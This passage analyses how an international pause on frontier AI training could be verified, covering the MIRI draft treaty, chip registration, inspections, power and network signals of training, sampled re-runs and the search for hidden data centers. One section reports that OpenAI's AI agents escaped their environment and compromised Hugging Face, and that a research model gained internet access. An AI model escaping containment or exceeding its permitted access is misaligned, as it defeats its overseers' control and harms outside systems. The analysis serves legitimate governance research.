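Under the draft, each government has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100e, with its location, chip types, quantities and any available serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, which stops an owner from writing off working chips as scrap.

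The limit of 16 H100e follows from the limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many.

Governments then consolidate the chips into a manageable number of monitored sites. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

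The draft's timetable for this work is inconsistent. In an appendix, the MIRI researchers expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 H100e on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The main text requires all of them to be registered within 120 days, so the researchers apparently expect governments to miss that deadline for the smallest clusters.

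The MIRI researchers argue that old chips need to be monitored too, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e can train the same model however many chips the rest of the world has.

Governments could find most privately owned chips by requiring owners to report them and checking the reports against sales records. Foreign inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities and check samples of their work. These checks would be much weaker against a government hiding its own project, so for those projects the draft relies on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum.

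### Monitoring new chips and declared sites

Production monitoring starts in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory and follows each AI chip until someone installs it at a declared site. Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The Executive Council can also cap yearly production, so that a country leaving the agreement wouldn't have a large stockpile of chips to train on.

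Most of the world's AI processors come from Taiwan, which many governments don't recognize as a state. The MIRI researchers point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That precedent suggests Taiwan may be willing to accept inspections under a pause. It is weaker evidence about China, which would have to rely on inspections in a place it claims as its territory.

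Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic provide continuous monitoring at declared sites. If inspectors can't verify what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to show its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run in writing.

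Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because the hypothetical site with 200,000 H100e could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two hours at 40% utilization. The low limit still gives inspectors a margin, since anyone trying to match Grok 4 at that site would have to keep breaking the rule for about five weeks.

### Challenge inspections and violations

A government with credible information about a suspected site can request a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials from another country can watch the site and search departing vehicles. The owner of a large data center would struggle to empty it in a day, but could stop a training run and delete the files. Challenge inspections would therefore be better at finding undeclared chips than at catching a run in progress.

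The draft allows 20 of these inspections per country each year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost seven years to visit all 137 American cryptocurrency mines that the EIA identified in 2024, though they could rule out many by other means.

A more serious weakness is that the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The MIRI researchers took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. However, no country has ever requested one, so the convention is evidence that governments will sign such a rule but doesn't show whether they would obey it.

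When a government reports a suspected violation, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but the same veto applies. Individual countries with credible evidence can bypass the veto by taking "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews these actions afterward.

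If one of the two main powers blocks an inspection, the draft therefore leaves the other few options short of sabotage, apart from sanctions that countries impose on their own. Giving up the veto over inspections would make the agreement safer for both powers, since each could settle a suspicion by inspecting the other.

### Which steps need consent

| Step | What outsiders could do alone | What needs consent |
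|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Compare the list with satellite images, trade records and intelligence | Getting the list and serial numbers |
| Consolidation | Watch construction at large sites | Counting chips and following them to a new site |
| Registration above 16 H100e | Very little for the smallest clusters | Sales records, searches and interviews |
| Production monitoring | Track known factories and trade in equipment | Counting chips inside the factories |
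| Use monitoring | Sometimes tell whether a site is running | Learning what the chips are computing |
| Challenge inspection | Gather grounds for suspicion | Entering the site |
| Response | Impose sanctions or take protective actions | Removing hardware peacefully |

Taiwan could open its factories' records to inspectors even if China or the United States objected, but checking how chips are used depends entirely on the cooperation of the country where they are located.

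### How soon verification could work

The MIRI researchers believe their agreement would work if governments adopted it today. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments can't yet verify rules about computing in data centers but could after five years of serious effort. Scher co-wrote both the agreement and the report.

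The two reports differ in what they assume governments will accept. The MIRI draft would place foreign inspectors inside data centers and require whatever they can't check to be switched off. Harack and colleagues look for a system that could cover even military computing without revealing secrets. They suggest that rivals jointly build a neutral data center, where software would check records of each side's computations without showing the data to the other. They also assume that developers can train efficiently across many small sites, which makes verification harder.

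Two other reports fall between these positions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) finds that most technical methods need years of research but that inspections can often substitute for them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that relies more on controls built into the chips. The estimates below are for developing each method, unless marked otherwise in the table.

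| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras, with unverifiable chips switched off | Available now, according to the MIRI draft |
| Monitoring equipment outside the chips | As little as several months to design, build and deploy, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Firmware that stops a chip until it receives a new license | Within a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues |
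| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Less than a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Tamper-proof monitor attached to each chip | Under two years for one version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; several years in Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| New security features inside chips | Two to five years, according to the MIRI draft, and then time to replace or retrofit old chips |

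These estimates are not all independent. Al Ramiah and colleagues took their figure for connection limits from Scher and Thiergart. They also doubt that such limits will stay useful, because developers are learning to train with much slower connections.

The clearest technical disagreement is about firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues call licensing through firmware updates easy, though they rate its resistance to tampering as low. The MIRI researchers point out that an owner could decline the update. Licensing through firmware would therefore help mainly with owners who already intend to comply, or whose chips inspectors can reach.

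Cost is the least developed part of these proposals. Harack and colleagues do not settle how much their network equipment would cost. Switching chips off while waiting for better technology would be expensive. At the prices used earlier, an idle site with 200,000 H100e would lose about $15 million of value a week. If the world has about 40 million H100e, leaving them all idle would waste roughly $3 billion a week, before counting the lost services. These losses would give governments a strong reason to accept inspectors instead of switching chips off.

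### Testing the arms-control comparisons

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides told each other where their strategic weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

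The comparison with missiles works fairly well for large data centers, which are also big, expensive and few. Epoch AI has cataloged 96 sites that hold almost half of the world's AI computing capacity. The comparison works badly for chips, because there are millions of them and each is small enough to move in a van. Data centers also differ from missiles in having commercial customers, whom their owners would want to keep serving during an inspection.

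The treaties that followed START show that such cooperation can break down. Russia suspended its participation in the latest one before it expired, accusing the United States of breaking the rules. If a country suspended its participation in a training pause, both countries would still have their chips and could start training almost at once. The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and have its AI chips removed or disabled, but it cites no treaty with a rule that strict.

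The IAEA is a better model for permanent monitoring. It watches more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Putting two at each of Epoch AI's 96 sites would take only 192 people, so staffing shouldn't be the main obstacle at large sites.

Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the IAEA with uncovering undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. It succeeded partly because inspectors can swab a surface and find traces of nuclear material long after the work has stopped. But a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that hasn't, and the resulting model can fit on a few hard drives. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to catch the run while it was happening or find records of it afterward.

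North Korea is also the clearest failure. Inspectors noticed the problem a decade before it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003, but neither detection nor the threat of sanctions stopped it from later testing a bomb.

### Limits on compute leave research free

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years could produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much compute today. To keep the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three, when verifiers would have to monitor individual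 computers.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible ways to verify such a ban.

Counting chips would not be enough to verify a pause. Scher cites a study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the new methods behind these models took fewer than 8 H100e to develop. That is below the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. Testing whether an idea works in large models takes more chips, so later stages of the research would be easier to notice.

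Scher relies more on people. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also reward whistleblowers, as American securities regulators do with 10% to 30% of the penalties they collect. At declared AI companies, software could review code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human review.

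Reviewing every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods would also help. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few chips, but it couldn't use the method on the largest clusters without exposing it. The check would fail if the laboratory had a large secret cluster of its own.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The paper is a good reply to the claim that nobody could verify research restrictions. Its argument is much weaker for a government with a secret data center, which Scher considers the hardest problem. AI systems that can do research themselves would make that problem worse, because a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it. Scher acknowledges that interviews and code reviews could also become tools of political repression.

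### Pause and pacing proposals in 2026

Most recent political proposals ask for much less than the MIRI draft. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The blogger thezvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because it asks only for preparation.

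The signatories want those tools because a company or country that slows down alone would fall behind its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. Verification helps because a company that can see its rivals stopping loses less by stopping too. Fortune calls the letter's language slightly vague, and the letter contains no limit that anyone could check.

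A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on AI developers to negotiate a pacing agreement at once and let third parties verify it. Companies could start this without a treaty by opening their records to auditors, but they would have no power to inspect a competitor that refused to join.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause and prefers legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his June proposal for mandatory testing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, adds evaluators inside AI companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

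An outsider could not check that waiting period from power use or chip counts, because the rule concerns which model a company's researchers use. The evaluators inside the company would have to check it, and they would have access only to companies under American law. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

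David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the largest developers, but it does not affect whether the rules can be verified.

### What outsiders could have confirmed about OpenAI's pause

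OpenAI has already stopped some of its work twice. In August 2026, it paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

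The second pause lasted 11 days, shorter than the 16 days between Landsat's passes. Even a sharper thermal camera would probably have shown warm data centers, since the pause didn't cover the models already serving customers. OpenAI's rental bills might not have changed either.

If OpenAI had paused training, hourly electricity readings might have shown a drop at a site devoted to one large run. But the utility couldn't have distinguished a pause from maintenance, and OpenAI could have kept the power steady by giving the chips other work. Final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, so even a complete record of the company's electricity use might have shown little change.

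The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI were in a better position to confirm the pause. Their records could show large jobs stopping on September 20 and restarting in October, though not necessarily which models those jobs were training. OpenAI's own logs could identify the models. The company says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could check a future pause by comparing that system's logs with the cloud companies' records, but only for chips the inspector knew OpenAI was using.

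## Telling training from permitted work at declared sites

Most proposed pauses would let companies keep running existing models, so even after counting every chip at a declared site, inspectors would still need to know whether the chips were training a new model.

Satellite images, customs records and company accounts can't distinguish training from permitted work, because they show what equipment a company has and not what the equipment is computing. The physical differences between training and inference last a few seconds at most or appear only on cables inside the building, so a verifier needs instruments on site or help from the people who work there to detect them.

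### How the two workloads differ

In each training step, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, a backward pass computes how each parameter should change, and an update changes the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much computation for the same text. But a site's total power doesn't show which job it is doing, because a busy inference site can draw as much power by processing more text.

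| Signal | Training | Inference | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Rises and falls across the site, about once a second | Irregular, with smaller swings | A fast meter that the owner can't alter |
| Traffic between chips | Regular exchanges among thousands of chips | Mostly within small groups of chips | Taps on the internal network, and a way to read encrypted data |
| Memory | Parameters and the extra values needed to update them | Parameters and users' current conversations | Trustworthy readings from the chip, or timed tests |
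| Outgoing traffic | Little until the finished model leaves | A steady stream of replies | Taps on every cable that leaves the site |

The power swings occur because thousands of chips calculate in step and then wait while they exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power drops by about 80% during the wait. The swings can be large enough to show up on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a yearlong record from the American utility Dominion with a cycle that repeated every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a stability problem. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference may involve fewer servers working in step, so its swings can be smaller.

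Grid companies don't want these power swings. Another utility, Southern Company, limits them to 10 MW at the frequencies typical of training. This gives data center operators good reason to smooth their power use, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the swings from a large training cluster. A steady reading at the grid connection is therefore not evidence that a site isn't training, because operators may smooth their power use even when they have nothing to hide.

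### What power measurements can detect

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter on a site's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Using five minutes of readings, their software detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't hiding them, and it gave a false alarm in 1% of the periods without a large run.

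These results come from simulated data, because facility measurements are proprietary. In each simulated site, one job accounted for 90% of the computing power, so the tests don't show how well the method would find a run on a small part of a site. The method identifies training by its regular rhythm, but some permitted work, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, has a similar rhythm.

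If 1% of five-minute periods produce a false alarm, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because each day has 288 such periods. The verifier can't treat a series of alarms as independent evidence, because readings from the same site resemble one another. Kimpson and colleagues also tried combining a whole day's readings into one test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

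Measurements of a single chip are more detailed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, five seconds at a time. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during each weight update, when the chip mostly moves data. The verifier owns the probe and doesn't have to trust the chip owner's software, but someone has to install the probe and probably stay on site to guard it.

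Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe differently. The verifier first records a chip doing permitted work, then looks for anything that differs from the recording. On one H200, this method found all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had placed among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

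At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which is reasonable because a large run needs many chips. The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on almost continuously while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. Other errors in the recording can make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong.

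Using the readings that chips already report about their own power, temperature and memory would be cheaper. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method works only if the readings are genuine, and the owner's software could report false ones unless new security features prevented it.

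### Memory and network traffic

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that current GPUs have no trustworthy record of their own use. They tested an alternative in which the verifier sends the chip a calculation and times the answer. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. A related test measures how fast the chip reads certain data, to check whether they are in its own memory. These tests can show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing, so they would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle.

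Taps on the cables between chips would reveal much more, but they would collect too much data to store. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, estimates that a tap on a fast link between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to keep only random samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

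Watching the cables that leave the building is easier. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes hashes of all incoming and outgoing data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and the verifier receives only these codes. The owner keeps the data and must later send any part the verifier requests to a secure facility, where software compares it with the hash. Optical splitters let the owner see everything sent to the verifier, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

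The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device wouldn't stop a forbidden training run, but it would make the finished model hard to send out over the network. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a hard drive.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

In a reinforcement learning run like Reflection's, around four-fifths of the chips only generate attempts at tasks, so a perfect classifier that looked at one chip at a time would correctly label them as inference. A verifier who sampled only a few chips could easily miss the chips doing the training.

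Reinforcement learning and serving customers still differ in two ways at the level of the whole site. When a company serves customers, the model's replies leave the building, whereas the attempts in reinforcement learning mostly go to other chips inside it. Reinforcement learning also requires sending new parameters to the generating chips each time the model changes, while a model that only serves customers can stay the same for weeks. Taps could be used to look for both signs, though none of the power experiments described above tested a large reinforcement learning run. A lack of outgoing replies would justify questions but would not prove that a company was training, because it might have a permitted reason to generate text for its own use, such as having a model write software.

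### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the ways of checking large-scale AI work into six layers. Each should provide evidence even if the others fail.

| Layer | What the verifier examines | Whom or what it has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Chip designers and manufacturers | Limited versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
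| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Taps that both sides have inspected | Some could fit existing sites; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, alongside re-run samples of declared work | Sensors that both sides have inspected, and a secure cluster for the re-runs | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
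| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Employees who are willing to speak | Ready now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Interviewers' ability to notice lies | Ready now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | A state's own agencies, or an ally's | In use for other purposes, with uncertain effectiveness |

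The paper dates from July 2025. The probe experiments have since made the third layer more concrete, though only on single chips.

The three layers that rely on people work better because AI projects involve so many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. To protect whistleblowers, a company could regularly send all relevant employees to an office run by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. As with secret research, these layers would weaken if AI systems replaced many of the employees.

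Baker and colleagues treat software that only sorts training from inference as a supplement to these layers, because it can't tell one kind of training from another. They also note that checking a general rule against AI development requires less detail, since it may be enough to know how much computing went into development and how much into other work. A simple ban on training is close to that case, but the MIRI draft allows some smaller runs, so a verifier would have to distinguish an approved run from a larger one.

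In the third layer, the verifier compares the hours the chips worked, as measured by sensors, with the hours the declared work should have taken. A large difference suggests undeclared work. The expected hours depend on the chips' utilization, which can range from below 1% to around 90%.

If better modeling reduced the error to 10%, 20,000 of the 200,000 H100e at the hypothetical site could still be doing something else. At 40% utilization, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than 18 hours, but would need more than ten weeks to reach 10^26. The sensors could therefore be adequate for verifying a high limit but nearly useless for a low one.

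### Re-running a sample of the work

Even if the hours add up, the owner may have described the work falsely. The verifier can check by repeating some of it. For inference, the verifier gives the declared model a random sample of past requests and compares its replies with the original ones. For training, the verifier starts from a saved copy of the model, repeats a short stretch with the declared code and data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. This would happen on a separate cluster that the verifier supplies and guards, while the owner controls what information leaves it.

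If a share *p* of the work is forbidden and the verifier checks *n* random samples, the chance of catching at least one forbidden piece is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the work is forbidden, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including some of it, and 300 have a 95% chance. The next table applies the formula to a year's work at the hypothetical site, assuming that the forbidden run used every chip at 40% utilization and that each sample covers an equal amount of chip time.

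| Size of forbidden run, FLOP | Time needed | Share of the year's work | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 weeks | 10% | 29 |
| 10^25 | 18 hours | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 10^24 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.02% | 15,000 |

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the samples at random, that the owner can't predict them, and that the records include all the work. The verifier can't sample a job that isn't listed, so re-running needs sensors or taps to show that the records are complete.

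The formula also assumes that checking a forbidden piece always exposes it. If 1% of the work were forbidden and each check of a forbidden piece worked only half the time, 300 samples would have a 78% chance of exposing any of it, instead of 95%. Honest work must also pass every time, because if 1% of honest samples failed to match, 300 samples would have a 95% chance of producing at least one mismatch at a compliant site.

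Results can fail to match even when a developer hasn't cheated, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even when run twice on the same chip. Baker and colleagues think developers could make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple changes. Training is harder to repeat exactly, but in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

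Reinforcement learning also rules out one safeguard against false training records, which is to have the developer use its data in a random order that the verifier can check. The model produces the data during training, so the developer can't shuffle them beforehand.

The owner also has to keep the records, including customers' requests, which may be private. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense. Keeping the records only briefly would help protect privacy, as would letting large customers keep their own logs.

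### Inspectors inside AI companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, propose "Whole-Lab Inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2026. Under this proposal, which needs no new technology, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and computing logs, but not change anything. AI systems could search the records for possible violations.

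Most AI companies already keep detailed records of employees' work, according to Choussat and Khoja, so giving inspectors access could be quick. Inspectors could also check rules that can't be checked with a power meter, for example by seeing whether AI systems were doing research on their own or which skills a company was training into a model. They could ask why a reinforcement learning job was running instead of trying to infer the reason from the chips.

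An obvious objection is that no country would let a rival read its companies' trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets easily, since employees change jobs and publish research, and governments can bribe insiders or hack networks. This is only partly convincing, because official access would be faster and more complete than theft and carry no risk of getting caught. The side with better methods would also give away more, and a rival that later left the agreement could use what it had learned.

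Inspectors could also be spies or saboteurs. Read-only access makes sabotage harder, but inspectors could still remember what they read. Baker and colleagues suggest escorting inspectors, as nuclear treaties do, and limiting interviews to agreed questions. They would also let as little information as possible leave the secure cluster, perhaps only a yes or no on whether the company had complied. These safeguards would make inspections easier to accept but would remove much of the broad access that makes Whole-Lab Inspection attractive.

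Some skeptics of a slowdown argue that a government could defeat any monitoring equipment now available. Choussat and Khoja answer that human inspectors don't depend on such equipment. But inspectors do depend on the company's logs, which a company working with its government could falsify. Inspectors could check the logs better if they could compare them with power readings from meters the company doesn't control. A training job that appeared in the power readings but not in the logs would need an explanation.

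Choussat and Khoja cite the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. That history shows that rivals will admit inspectors to very sensitive places. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build one, while a company's code shows exactly how it trains its models.

Inspectors can start with limited access and seek more if a finding is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for such cases. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then could check more samples, and later read the code itself. In an emergency, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Routine checks would rely on meters and random samples, and a company would have to reveal its secrets only if it couldn't explain a discrepancy.

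## Finding undeclared sites, and how small they can be

Meters and inspectors are useful only at sites the verifier knows about, and a government planning to break a pause would probably train somewhere else. How well a pause can be verified therefore depends heavily on how small a site can be and still be found.

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote *How to Catch a GPU* largely to answer that question. They start from the rule that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement. Like the MIRI draft, they treat monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones as separate tasks. They conclude that the third is the most likely to become impossible as the forbidden training run gets smaller.

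### Why the search fails first

The other two tasks have a crude fallback, which is to switch off the monitored chips or stop the factories. Either step would be very expensive, but it would work for almost any limit because everyone already knows where the chips or factories are. Undeclared sites have no such fallback, because someone has to find them before they can be switched off.

A very low limit would weaken the controls on factories too, because simpler chips from a secret plant might then be enough to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a plant would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

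The search at least has to succeed only once. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow, and it will shrink as old chips fail.

### From cooling towers to a shipping container

The outward signs of a data center fade quickly as it gets smaller. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes. The worldwide counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably misses many Chinese sites.

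| | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Cooling | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Two to six small cooling units on a 12-meter container |
| Where else such cooling is common | Very large buildings | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 43% of American commercial buildings |
| Data centers worldwide of at least this power | 335 to 1,325 | Between the other two counts | 10,000 to 30,000 |

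The clue to a data center with 10,000 H100e is that it has cooling towers despite its small size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, but cooling towers are usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Looking only at small buildings with towers narrows a search a great deal, but 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000. An analyst would also have to distinguish a data center's towers, which stand in tall rows on the ground, from the small units on some office roofs.

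A site with 1,000 H100e would have no cooling towers, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. It would use chillers instead, which would look normal on a hotel. A site with 100 H100e has no distinctive equipment outside.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A steady 0.1 MW is an ordinary load for a business with large refrigerators or telephone equipment, and the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

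Other sensors don't help much with the search. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of a building. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment can work even on underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Intercepted communications are a weak sign because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

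### The evidence for a 10 MW limit

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. A classifier that could find half of all such sites would miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

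A search also needs a low rate of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings in one country would produce a thousand false alarms. The MIRI draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so visiting all thousand would take 50 years. Analysts could clear many of them without a visit, using better images or a few phone calls.

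All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners deliberately concealed sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. They consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide, which seems right, since it would cost about $3.3 billion at the prices used earlier and give off more than 100 MW of heat. But the range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they describe concealment as under-investigated. Intelligence agencies may also find sites that open research can't.

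### Which proposed limits outsiders could check

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set a fixed ceiling on training compute. Two are the MIRI draft and the "pause button" proposal from Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two, both from 2025, are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

The table shows how long 10,000 H100e would take to reach each ceiling at 40% utilization, and how many H100e could reach it in a year. Developers normally spend less than a year on a run, but if a pause also slowed progress in chips and research, a violator would have less reason to wait for better chips or methods.

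| Proposal | Ceiling, FLOP | Time for 10,000 H100e | H100e needed in a year | Could it rest on outside detection alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 35 hours | 40 | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 15 days | 400 | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 4 years | 40,000 | Only if nobody hides a site |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 4 years | 40,000 | Only if nobody hides a site |

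Forty H100e fit in five ordinary servers, which no satellite will find, so the MIRI draft relies on registration, sales records and informants. A year-long run at the 10^27 ceiling would need about 40 MW, which is well above the detection limit but still in the range where a concealed site might be missed. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100e, which would be much harder to hide.

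Outsiders have the best chance of checking the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, which would allow a training run with twice the compute of Grok 4's.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also ban clusters above a certain speed. Converted at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the limits are about 5,000 H100e in *A Narrow Path* and 50,000 in *Keep the Future Human*. A cluster of 5,000 H100e is too small to find reliably from outside, even if its owner isn't hiding it. Both proposals would also require licenses for much smaller clusters, starting at about 50 and 500 H100e respectively.

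According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues include any measure for finding hidden sites. This gap is especially serious for the Al Ramiah proposal, because its ceiling is low enough that a hidden site with 400 H100e would matter.

### Why most unmapped capacity isn't hidden

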